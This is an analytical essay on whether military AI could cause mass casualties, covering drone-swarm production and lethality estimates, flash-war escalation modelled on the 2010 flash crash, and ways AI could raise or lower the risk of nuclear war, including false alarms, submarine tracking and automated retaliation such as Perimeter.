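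The Russian figures are harder to reconcile. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in May that Russia planned to make 7.3 million FPV drones this year, according to Новини.LIVE's *Сирський*. But TechRadar's *L'Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque* (2026) cites Ukrainian intelligence assessments of between 1.2 and 1.8 million drones a year. Both figures come from Ukraine, Russia's enemy, and at least one is far off, though some of the gap may reflect the difference between planned and actual production.

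TechRadar reports that China makes about two million drones a year, most of them simple civilian models. This looks low, given that Chinese companies dominate a consumer market that sold around five million drones in 2020. China could presumably make far more weapons if it converted its civilian drone factories. Figures for the United States are sparse. UA.News reports that the Pentagon recently ordered another 1,320 FPV drones from a Ukrainian company, but one contract with a foreign supplier is little evidence of how many drones American industry makes.

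By Aguirre's arithmetic, killing a million people would take two million drones. Even on the analysts' lower estimate, Ukraine, a middle-sized country under bombardment, now makes that many in less than five months. The argument from scarce supply therefore no longer works, but Maas and colleagues' other reasons for their conclusion have held up better.

### Why a million drones would not mean a million deaths

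Most of the drones in these totals are not autonomous weapons and don't form swarms. Each FPV drone normally has a pilot, so an army with seven million drones can fly only as many at once as it has trained crews for. Russell expects autonomy to remove this limit, and states are working toward that. Britain, for instance, has signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to help develop swarms. Until autonomous swarms work in large numbers, a single commander could kill fewer people than drone production suggests.

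Range is a harder problem to solve. Ukraine's drones have created a strike zone up to 20 kilometres deep, which the defence ministry hopes to extend to 100. A country with millions of these drones still couldn't hit a city on another continent, and a global catastrophe has to reach several regions of the world. Drones that fly much further are bigger, more expensive and far fewer. Russia's order for long-range drones this year is just over 100,000, according to Katola (2026), in *Russia replaces its missiles as fast as it fires them*. Each can kill more than one person, but Ukrainian intelligence sees the order mainly as a way to exhaust Ukraine's air defences. Aguirre assumed that delivery would double the cost, which may be much too low for an attack across an ocean.

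Aguirre's assumption that half the drones would kill someone also looks high. In April 2026, Ukrainian drone crews flew almost 357,000 missions and hit more than 160,700 confirmed targets, according to Syrskyi. That success rate of about 45 per cent is close to Aguirre's half, but many of the targets were vehicles, equipment or positions. Ukraine says that weapons of every kind killed or seriously wounded just over 35,000 Russian soldiers that month, so drones caused at most about one such casualty for every ten missions. If one drone in ten killed someone, a million deaths would take ten million drones.

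This test is imperfect because some of the missions were for other purposes, such as reconnaissance, and because soldiers who expect drones dig in, spread out and hide. Civilians caught by surprise would be easier to kill, at least on the first day. After that, the survivors would stay indoors, and the attacker would have to find people scattered across thousands of buildings. Brovdi says his forces in Ukraine killed more than 50,900 Russians in the first five months of 2026. At that rate, they would need over eight years to kill a million.

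Defences would reduce the toll further, though nobody can estimate well by how much. Kallenborn cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market, and simple measures such as nets also work against some drones. He cautions that the performance of many of these defences is still uncertain, and civilians have almost none of them. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*, reports that shooting down one Russian jet-powered drone costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the method, and that only cheap interceptor drones keep the defence affordable. Still, Russia and Ukraine are both adapting. Russia is hurriedly forming four regiments, 24 battalions and 162 batteries to counter Ukrainian drones, none of which were in its original plans. If an attacker spent years building a huge swarm, other countries could use that time to prepare.

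The states best able to build such a swarm mostly have nuclear weapons already. Maas and colleagues cite estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean warhead, and $48.5 million for an American Minuteman III missile with three warheads. Aguirre's hypothetical drone attack on 100,000 people would cost about the same, at $40 million, and would be less certain to work. Kallenborn thinks swarms would make a poor deterrent because a threat has to be reliable to deter anyone. A government without nuclear weapons might see more value in swarms, since drones need no enriched uranium or plutonium. But if it used them to destroy a nuclear power's cities, it would have to expect a nuclear reply, and nuclear weapons might then cause most of the deaths in that war.

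### Turchin's conditions

Turchin turned objections like these into a list of conditions. He argues that drone swarms could become a global catastrophic risk if:

- artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks, arrives later than cheap robots do;
- drones become extremely cheap to make, at less than a dollar each;
- defences fall behind;
- the world's armed forces come to treat swarms as a strategic weapon for use against civilians.

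The boom in drone production since 2023 is relevant mostly to the price condition, and drones still cost far more than Turchin's threshold of a dollar each. He estimated that making a thousand times as many drones would cut the cost of each one to about a seventh, so a 100-dollar drone would still cost around 14 dollars. But his threshold is meant for attacks on the scale of the whole human population. Based on the calculations for Ukraine, enough drones to kill a million people seem affordable at today's prices. At that scale, defences and the intentions of governments matter more than price.

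He thought swarms alone were unlikely to cause human extinction, and put the chance at roughly 1 per cent, a figure he had not calculated. He was more worried that they would add to the destruction in a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons.

Drones could also kill a million people in a single country, which would be a genocide but not a global catastrophe. Maas and colleagues list mass killing by a government of its own people among the cases that need more research, and Kallenborn warns that some states may want swarms for genocide. Several obstacles to a global attack would matter much less here, because the victims would be within range, few would have any defence, and the attack need not threaten any nuclear power. Killing on this scale does not require advanced weapons. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed largely with machetes and clubs murdered at least half a million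 people in about a hundred days. But the organisers needed many people willing to take part, and autonomous weapons could let a government kill as many with far fewer participants.

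## How automated forces could escalate faster than leaders can act

Even if drone swarms could not kill a million people by themselves, they might start a war that did. The best-known account of how this could happen is the flash war argument, which concerns how likely a great war is, not how destructive it would be. Its leading advocate is Paul Scharre, the analyst who dismissed "Slaughterbots" as science fiction. He led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, and set out the argument in *Army of None* (2018).

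Suppose two hostile states patrol a disputed border with armed autonomous vehicles that are allowed to fire in self-defence. One vehicle strays across the line because of a navigation fault, and a vehicle on the other side opens fire. The first side's network registers an attack and launches nearby drones. The rival network detects the drones and fires missiles at their base. Meanwhile, the commanders have received a report of a border incident. They have to find out what happened and whether it is still going on, then reach someone with the authority to stop it. By then the incident has become a battle, both sides have dead soldiers, and each side's data show the other attacking.

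Heather Roff, who studies the ethics of new technologies, gave Scharre a similar example set on the border of India and Pakistan. She worried more about networks of weapons authorized to escalate than about any single weapon. One mistake can be enough to start a chain of escalation, even if every machine after that works exactly as its designers intended.

Governments might accept this risk because they fear being slower than a rival. In 2016 Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said the United States would let machines decide to kill only where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a competitor more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider (Altmann and Sauer, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, 2017). Some Chinese military writers expect a "battlefield singularity", when combat becomes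 too fast for people to follow. In *Hyperwar*, Scharre considers this unlikely in the near or even medium term. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that the shift might take several decades.

Human approval of every attack might not prevent a flash war, because decision-support systems could also drive escalation. *The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) imagines a war between the United States and China in which neither side has fully autonomous weapons. After a collision sinks a Chinese vessel carrying secret weapons, a Chinese advisory system automatically raises readiness in logistics, cyber forces and power supply. An American system flags this as possible preparation for an attack and recommends a show of force, and the Chinese system then recommends striking first. Leaders approve each use of force because the systems have usually been right and there is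 no time to check, and millions of people die within two hours.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The term "flash war" is modelled on the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs drove American share prices down and up again within half an hour. Investors were already nervous about European government debt, and the main share indices were down more than 4 per cent. At 2:32 p.m., Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a contract to buy or sell at a future date, at a price tied to the S&P 500 index of large American companies. To avoid flooding the market, the firm used a program that sold the contracts at 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

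This rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded 27,000 contracts. These trades raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and buy orders had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning, according to the official findings quoted in *The Flash Crash*. Share indices fell a further 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, according to *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a joint report by two US financial regulators, the CFTC and the SEC.

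At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in E-minis for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. Prices soon recovered. More than 20,000 trades had gone through at absurd prices, some at a cent and others at $100,000. After the markets closed, the exchanges cancelled those that were clearly errors.

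Researchers still disagree about the causes. A London trader, Navinder Sarao, later admitted to manipulating the same market that day with large orders he meant to cancel. On a calmer day, the Kansas firm's program might have done no harm.

The trades were far too fast for people to follow. The slide as a whole took about 13 minutes, so in principle people had time to act, but few could see what was driving it. Some investors deepened the fall by selling, as Brown, Gould and Hamilton point out in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. Even people who understand a fault may be unable to stop it. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital saw at once that something was wrong with its new software, which was buying high and selling low. But its developers had not built an off switch, and the firm took 45 minutes to halt the program, losing $460 million.

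### An invented example of feedback

The crash grew because each round of trading led to more selling. A military version would depend on a similar rule, and invented numbers show how much the rule matters. Suppose two automated systems answer each other every 10 seconds and people need 5 minutes to intervene. In that time, 30 exchanges pass:

5 minutes ÷ 10 seconds = 30 exchanges

If each response is 1.2 times as strong as the last, force grows about 237-fold:

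1.2³⁰ ≈ 237

If each response is 0.9 times as strong as the last, force shrinks to about 4 per cent of its original level:

0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04

The systems are equally fast in both cases, so speed alone does not cause a flash war. Speed makes a rule of escalating more dangerous because it allows more exchanges before people can step in. If the escalating systems responded to each other once a minute instead, people would step in after five exchanges, when force had grown only about 2.5-fold.

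The two sides could follow different rules. If one always responds with 1.2 times the force it received and the other with 0.8 times, each round trip multiplies the force by 0.96, and the fight slowly dies down. So one cautious side could calm an exchange without the other's agreement, but only by hitting back less hard than it was hit.

A little caution on one side may not stop automated systems from escalating. *Army of None* illustrates this with a price war between two booksellers on Amazon. Each day, one seller's software set its price for a biology book at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other seller's software then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Although one side always undercut the other, the prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and peaked at $23,698,655.93. From $135, roughly where the price later settled, the climb would have taken about seven weeks. The sellers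 had plenty of time to intervene, but for a long while nobody was watching the prices.

Real fighting would not grow this steadily. A fight that began with one missile and grew by a fifth at every step would use about 1,400 missiles in five minutes, and the two sides might not have that many within range. The example also measures escalation only by the amount of force used. An essay in The Forge, an Australian military publication, draws on the strategists Thomas Schelling and Richard Smoke, who thought of escalation as crossing limits that both sides recognise, such as a border or a ban on hitting cities. One small strike that crosses such a limit could matter more than a hundred shots that stay within it.

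### What could act as a circuit breaker

After the crash, US regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share's price stays outside a band around its recent average for more than 15 seconds, trading in it stops for five minutes. These breakers limit the damage from sudden crashes but don't prevent them. On one day in August 2015, they tripped more than 1,200 times.

Circuit breakers that pause trading work because an exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it. No one has that authority in a war, and a state that paused alone would leave itself open to attack. Scharre made this comparison in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), warning that battlefields have no such fail-safes. Exchanges could also cancel the worst trades afterwards, a remedy that war lacks.

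Brown, Gould and Hamilton propose a circuit breaker for war, required by an international treaty. It would rely on an "escalation metric" that tracked, for example, the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons in use. If the metric rose too fast, autonomous weapons and decision-support systems on all sides would pause or scale back their attacks, while surveillance continued. Brown, Gould and Hamilton accept that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the threshold. A more basic difficulty is that each side would have to trust that the other had installed the breaker and would not remove it once a war began, and few armed forces would let a rival inspect their code.

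States could limit their own weapons without a treaty, for instance by programming them to stop after a set number of shots or to ask permission before firing beyond a certain area. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea, under which rivals would share information about such deployments. The Forge recommends extending crisis hotlines to military commanders, since a call between heads of government may come too late. These measures could shorten the five minutes that people need in the example, but they would not stop the exchanges that take place before anyone makes a call.

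### Other ways to escalate

Automated forces could also make escalation more likely even when events move at ordinary human speed, for example if officials mistake a malfunction for a deliberate attack. Soldiers seldom all make the same mistake, but *Army of None* points out that a flaw in one autonomous weapon probably exists in every copy of it. If dozens of them misfired together, this would look very much like a coordinated attack, and the other side would have little reason to believe an apology.

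Unmanned forces also send unclear signals. A government that sends a crewed ship into disputed waters shows that it is willing to risk its sailors. A drone in the same place might be a threat, a low-risk test of the other side's reactions, or lost. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan then announced that it would shoot down any drone that entered its territory, a more aggressive rule than it applied to crewed aircraft. China replied that it would treat such an attack as an act of war and strike back.

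The strength of automated forces is also hard to judge. Scharre told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that states can count each other's tanks and aircraft but have no good way to compare swarming software without fighting. Both sides might therefore expect to win a war between them.

Leaders also take less political risk when they use unmanned forces, because they won't have to explain a pilot's death if a drone is shot down. The Forge calls this a moral hazard, meaning that people take greater risks when they are shielded from the consequences. In February 2018 an armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace. Israel shot it down and bombed the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia intervened and calmed the exchange. The Forge judges that Iran would probably not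 have taken the risk with a crewed aircraft, though this is an inference about Iranian motives. People decided on the strikes that followed, so the escalation did not depend on machine speed.

### Objections to the argument

Missiles and ships take time to arrive, however quickly a computer decides to send them. Bradford Tousley, then an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that this was why he was not worried about a flash war. A hypersonic weapon that takes 20 minutes to fly 700 miles still gives people that long to respond. In the invented example, they would have time to intervene before the first strike landed. A government also doesn't have to decide faster just because it can. Speed helps only if the government would lose something by waiting, such as weapons that the incoming strike would destroy. Otherwise it does better to check the warning. This objection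 is weaker if automated systems respond to launches instead of impacts, because sensors can detect a launch long before the missile arrives, and commanders can't call most missiles back.

States also have strong reasons to keep control over escalation. Horowitz argues that many predictions of disaster assume that governments will act against their own interests. Leaders dislike giving up options in a crisis, and armed forces want weapons that work. In the United States, the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly has been a major obstacle to using it in critical systems. Scharre agrees that armed forces are cautious, noting that crews have seldom used the automatic modes of warships' missile defences in combat, though they have had them for decades. He worries that a less cautious rival might gain an advantage and force the others to follow. Horowitz expects a nuclear-armed state's caution to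 depend on whether it trusts its ability to strike back.

If leaders let machines decide when to attack, they would give up the chance to reconsider. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy's advisers agreed in advance to attack if anyone shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba. When it happened, they reconsidered because it might have been an accident, whereas a machine programmed with their original decision would have attacked.

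Another objection is that destroyed machines may provoke less anger than dead crews. Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey have all shot down drones over territory they controlled without setting off a larger war. The Forge acknowledges that war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg also support this. In 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran but called it off less than an hour before it was due, and the United States used cyberattacks instead. The Forge blames moral hazard for Iran's decision to fire, but the case is at least as good evidence for restraint, since the strike would have been much harder to cancel if a crew had died. Drones may well cause more incidents while making each one less likely to escalate.

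Better information could also calm a crisis. AI that combined satellite and radar data might expose a false alarm before anyone acted on it, and could make a surprise attack harder to prepare in secret. In Scharre's example, American intelligence detected Russia's build-up before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine and shared what it found with allies. Russia invaded anyway, so information does little to stop a government that has chosen war. It should help more when neither side wants to fight, as in the flash war scenario.

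### Where the argument holds best

A flash war requires several conditions. Both sides must let machines respond without human approval, or approve their recommendations almost automatically. The responses must, on balance, be stronger than what provoked them, and must take effect before people can step in. A flash war could become a planetary-scale war only if the fighting continued after leaders found out. A few minutes of automated combat might sink a fleet, but killing millions of people with conventional weapons would take far longer. By then leaders would be making decisions again and would have a chance to stop, though they might be angry, misinformed or afraid of looking weak.

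Cyber operations most easily meet the condition about speed, because nothing has to cross physical distance. Tousley made an exception for them and for electronic warfare, such as jamming radars, where harm can occur within milliseconds. Attackers also have a practical reason to let programs act on their own, since a program inside an isolated network may have no link to the people who sent it. This was true of Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010 that apparently sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges. It infected more than 100,000 computers, though its designers had made it do nothing on machines without the equipment it targeted. In 2016 DARPA held a contest in which seven autonomous systems attacked weaknesses in one another's software while repairing their own.

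The argument is also fairly strong for short-range combat, such as between nearby warships or between swarms across a front line. Weapons may arrive within seconds, and the side that fires first may destroy the other's ability to fire back, so commanders have good reason to automate. But the short range also limits how far the damage can spread unless people make new decisions.

A cyber exchange has no such geographical limit, although it would probably kill few people directly. It could lead to a much deadlier conflict if it reached networks that nuclear forces also use, because the other side might think the intruder was preparing a first strike.

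## How AI could make nuclear war more likely

AI could help to start a nuclear war in several ways, including through an intruder in a shared network. Maas and colleagues describe six, all of which concern how likely such a war is.

### Six routes to a launch

The most direct way AI could make nuclear war more likely is by automating part of the decision to use nuclear weapons. A state might let software authorise a launch, or pick the targets once a leader gives the order, without anyone checking its choices. A sensor fault or software error could then lead straight to a strike.

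AI could also put pressure on leaders deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. If it speeds up the fighting and increases the number of reports they receive, they have less time to check a warning and may act on a false one. A government also has a reason to hurry if it believes a rival's AI lets the rival move faster, even if that AI works poorly.

Software that manages a power grid could also raise the risk of nuclear war. If it cut power to an early-warning radar during a crisis, the officers on duty would see their screens go blank and have to guess whether the cause was a fault or the start of an attack.

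Forged information could also make nuclear war more likely. A convincing fake video of missile crews preparing to fire might lead a government to raise its alert level, which its rival would notice and respond to. A third country could plant the forgery to set two enemies against each other, which researchers call catalytic escalation. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) reports that American and Pakistani leaders have already reacted to AI-generated images. A forgery alone would probably not cause a launch, because it can't make missiles appear on radar, but it could make leaders more likely to believe a later false alarm.

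AI could also help attackers break into nuclear command and control systems, and the victim might take the intrusion for the start of a first strike. *Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) warns that this could happen even if the attacker had no interest in nuclear forces, because the major powers use the same early-warning and communications links for nuclear and conventional forces. Other attackers would target nuclear missiles on purpose. American planners call stopping a missile before it flies "left of launch", a phrase The New Republic traces to a 2014 memo between the heads of the Army and the Navy. The magazine reports that AI increasingly helps to predict launches and choose what to disable. A country that suspected its missiles might fail when it tried to use them would have a reason to fire them early or build more.

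Finally, AI could make nuclear war more likely by upsetting the balance between nuclear forces. It could help one side find the other's hidden weapons, which would make a first strike more tempting. Drones that linger near a missile base may look like scouts for such a strike even if they are only watching. Autonomous weapons could also attack sites linked to nuclear forces. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) says that India attacked nuclear-related infrastructure in its 2025 war with Pakistan, though India denied hitting a suspected warhead store. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such an attack does not always lead to a nuclear response.

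### A false alarm and a few minutes to judge it

A leader warned of incoming missiles can launch before they land, or wait and risk losing weapons on the ground. AI Frontiers estimates that leaders have roughly 15 to 30 minutes to check the warning and choose a response. It expects them to have less than ten minutes for hypersonic glide weapons, which steer around sensors and defences. Little of this pressure comes from AI. The gliders use some AI to steer, but leaders had only minutes to decide long before machine learning. Satellites can still detect the heat of the rockets that launch the gliders, so leaders mainly lose the later confirmation by radar.

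AI has more influence over how people interpret a warning. Real nuclear attacks are so rare that even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks, and that it gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. The chance that any one alarm is real is then about 1 per cent:

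(0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.01

In a severe crisis, officials might put the chance of an attack that day at 1 in 100. The same alarm from the same system would then seem about 91 per cent likely to be real:

(0.99 × 0.01) ÷ (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

A false alarm is most dangerous when leaders already expect an attack. If they expect one because an AI system misread the other side's troop movements, and the alarm comes from software with the same flaw, they will treat two errors with the same cause as independent evidence of an attack.

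Automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, could lead officers to accept a false alarm. An officer may distrust an alarm that doesn't fit the political situation, as a Soviet officer did in 1983. That may be harder for someone who has watched a system give correct answers for years, especially if it reports high confidence and can't explain why. Accuracy in peacetime is also weak evidence that a system will work in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) calls the difference between peacetime and crisis data one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. In a crisis, submarines leave port, leaders move to bunkers and missile crews disperse, often as a precaution. Software trained on peacetime data could classify these moves as preparation for an attack, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to correct it.

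The Soviet Union tried something similar with much simpler technology, a computer program called VRYAN that assessed the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), bias in this assessment contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness in response to a NATO exercise. Soviet leaders already feared an attack, so it is hard to say how much the program contributed. But a program like this can turn its users' fears into a number that they mistake for independent evidence.

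### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Sam Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that states struggle to fully impose their political preferences on nuclear-armed rivals because they fear retaliation. A state that could destroy a rival's hidden nuclear weapons would no longer face this limit, and might strike first in a crisis or threaten to.

Mobile missiles are the easier of the two to find. They travel on large trucks, and their crews hide them in tunnels, forests and sheds. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) discusses a proposal to track them with satellites that pass over the roads every 24 minutes, supported by drones watching from a distance. The gap between passes matters a great deal. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could go 16 kilometres in 24 minutes, so by the next pass it might be anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres:

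π × 16² ≈ 800

Roads and terrain would rule out most of that area, and AI could search the new images much faster than people can. The crew could still drive into a tunnel or park beside a decoy. A missile from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, which gives the launcher time to escape unless the attacker can redirect the warhead in flight. The software also has few reliable images of mobile launchers to train on. Maas and colleagues cite the view that this will be a lasting obstacle, though a rival that watched the same bases for years would gradually collect more images.

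Submarines are much harder to find. Radio waves hardly penetrate seawater, and light reaches a couple of hundred metres at best, so searchers rely mostly on sound. A modern missile submarine moves slowly and can be quieter than the sea around it, and layers of warmer and colder water bend what little sound it makes. Magnetic sensors can detect its steel hull, but the signal weakens with the cube of the distance. A sensor a thousand times as sensitive would therefore reach only ten times as far, and natural variations in the Earth's magnetic field would interfere with its readings.

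A search also has to be nearly continuous. A submarine that slips away at nine kilometres an hour could be anywhere within about 250 square kilometres after an hour. After a day, the area is about 147,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Bangladesh:

π × (9 × 24)² ≈ 147,000

Navies might try to follow each submarine with underwater drones. A small, battery-powered drone can't run at high speed for long, and it can't report by radio from deep underwater. If it reports by sound, it reveals its presence.

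Specialists disagree about how long these limits will last. David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering at City St George's in London, wrote in 2025 that the ocean is becoming "transparent to the eyes of machines". In *Transparent Oceans?*, Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues worked from the physics of detection and warned that hiding missile submarines might become impossible. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. The only real improvement Sanchez found was AI's ability to pick fainter signals out of underwater microphone recordings. Sanchez considers this gain incremental and sees no meaningful near-term threat to the submarines that can survive an attack today.

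The newer, more sceptical study seems more convincing about the coming years, because anyone who claims that the oceans are becoming transparent has to name a technology that is making them so. It is less reassuring about later decades, because navies keep missile submarines in service for 30 or 40 years, and a boat that enters service now will have to stay hidden from sensors that nobody has built yet.

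An attacker would also have to destroy nearly everything at once. Suppose a country has 4 submarines at sea and 50 mobile launchers, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 54 is about 6 per cent:

0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06

An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each target would still leave at least one intact about 42 per cent of the time, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. But this assumes the attempts are independent, and they might not be. A single breakthrough could expose every submarine of the same design, which is one reason to hide weapons in several different ways.

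Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could nevertheless make a disarming strike possible. Besides tracking its rival's nuclear forces, a state with such a lead might disrupt the rival's launch orders and shoot down some of the surviving missiles, and each of these would make the others easier. Countries with small arsenals would be most at risk. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads and China about 600, by AI Frontiers' count, and North Korea has far fewer.

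The fear could cause harm even if the tracking never works. "Autonomous systems don't need to kill people to undermine stability," Edward Geist of RAND said in a World Economic Forum article (2018). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that nuclear powers that feared for their weapons would have to take more and more ambiguous signs of attack seriously. They would then have more reason to believe a false alarm and less time to assess it.

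Governments are poor judges of such threats. In the 1950s, Americans believed in a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but neither existed. A frightened government can also respond in ways that make war less likely, such as building quieter submarines or better decoys. But these take years, while putting nuclear forces on higher alert, which is riskier, takes only hours.

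### Perimeter and automated retaliation

A state that can't be sure its leaders would survive a first strike might automate its retaliation. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this reason. In late 1983 the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which Soviet leaders feared could reach their command posts in about ten minutes.

The Soviet Perimeter system entered service in 1985. By most accounts, once someone switched it on, it used light, radiation and seismic sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and checked whether it could still reach the high command. If it detected explosions and got no reply from the high command, authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that would fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the remaining missiles. Soviet planners considered a version without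 the officers but rejected it.

People who worked on Perimeter later defended it as a safeguard. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that the Soviet Union would retaliate even if Moscow was destroyed. That removed the main reason to launch on a false alarm. This effect did not depend on the Americans knowing about Perimeter, which the Soviet Union kept secret, but the secrecy meant that the system did not deter anyone.

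The system was more likely to be triggered by mistake during a large conventional war. In peacetime, a false sign of nuclear explosions would be unlikely to coincide with a loss of contact with Moscow. In a war, bombing or a cyberattack could cut communications, and then one faulty reading of the explosions might have been enough to hand the decision to the officers in the bunker. Cut off from everyone, they would have had to judge whether their country had suffered a nuclear attack.

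In 2019, two American defence writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence." *Out of the Loop Again* describes their reasoning that hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave so little time that an attack might cripple American nuclear command before a president could respond. Researchers have since run experiments on how people respond to automated nuclear threats.

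Perimeter applied a short list of conditions that its designers could write down and test one by one. An AI version that learned from data would be attractive because it could weigh much vaguer evidence, but it would add a risk, because nobody could be sure beforehand how it would respond to an unfamiliar situation. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Klare in 2019 that nobody was keener on military AI than he was, but that nuclear command and control was the "one area where I pause".

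A state with well-hidden submarines has little use for automated retaliation, because its submarines can strike back hours or days after an attack, provided that their crews still have a valid order or standing instructions. If AI made submarines easier to find, the case for automated retaliation would become stronger, and a government that had long rejected it might reconsider.

### Flaws in human judgment

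AI could also contribute to a nuclear war without any false alarm or new weapon. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, an analysis in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's AI can worsen known psychological weaknesses. One is psychic numbing, in which people's feelings do not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so a million deaths may move them little more than a hundred thousand. Another is that people can focus on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, and neglect a vaguer but much larger harm, such as global famine.

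*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) gives the full results of survey experiments with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win. A nuclear strike on a major city would end it sooner, with no further American troop deaths. In one group, 31.6 per cent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the war. In another group, the strike would kill 2 million, and support was four percentage points lower, at 27.6 per cent.

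Participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1 per cent, so the comparison did make participants give more weight to the larger death toll. But overall support for using either nuclear weapon rose to 40 per cent, because the smaller strike now looked moderate.

This experiment shows how much a choice can depend on the list of options. It cannot show that AI makes leaders more willing to use nuclear weapons, because AI was not part of it and the participants were ordinary citizens with no advisers and nothing at stake. But decision-support systems may come to write such lists. The Arms Control Association worries that commanders under pressure will receive algorithm-generated menus of responses that leave out more creative solutions. A menu that put a huge strike next to a small one could make the small one look restrained, even if every casualty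 estimate on it was correct.

Slovic and Lin stress that an AI's accuracy offers limited protection. In their hypothetical military exercise, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as possible preparation for an attack. The official makes the error, but without the AI, the official might not have heard about the launchers, or might have heard a day later with an analyst's explanation.

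*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* lists other biases that new technology may aggravate, including overconfidence and the illusion of validity, the tendency to trust a judgment because the evidence seems to fit together neatly. A fluent summary written by AI could encourage this illusion, since it may hide gaps that would be visible in a stack of contradictory reports.

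The same findings suggest that AI could also help make nuclear war less likely. Software could show a leader how each option would affect food supplies a year later, or always list waiting as an option. It is unclear whether armed forces would buy such software.

### How AI could make deterrence safer

Better warning is the most obvious benefit, since AI might recognise sunlight on clouds or a scientific rocket for what it is. Fewer false alarms should mean fewer chances of a mistaken launch, but only if people don't become too trusting:

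chance of a mistaken launch ≈ number of false alarms × chance that leaders act on one

Suppose a country has ten false alarms in a decade and its leaders have a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting on each. The chance of a mistaken launch over the decade is about 1 in 1,000. If AI cuts the false alarms to one, the country is safer as long as its leaders become less than ten times as likely to act on it. If trust in the new system makes them 20 times as likely to act, the chance of a mistaken launch doubles to 1 in 500. Nobody has measured either number for a real nuclear force. It is plausible that AI would reduce the danger, but this depends on training officers to doubt a system that is nearly always right.

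AI could also reduce the pressure to launch quickly by making communications more secure. A leader who fears that the first explosions will cut the links to the missiles has a reason to order a launch immediately. If AI helped to repel cyberattacks and reroute messages around damaged stations, that leader could wait for more information. This would provide much of the benefit that Perimeter's defenders claimed for that system, without handing the decision to a machine. But the AI would have to work reliably during an attack, and governments would have to believe that it would.

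If everyone could see submarines, the weapons that make retaliation certain would be exposed, which could easily make nuclear war more likely overall. Stupples allows that a surprise attack would also become harder to prepare. That may be true of an attack launched from submarines, and it might have a calming effect.

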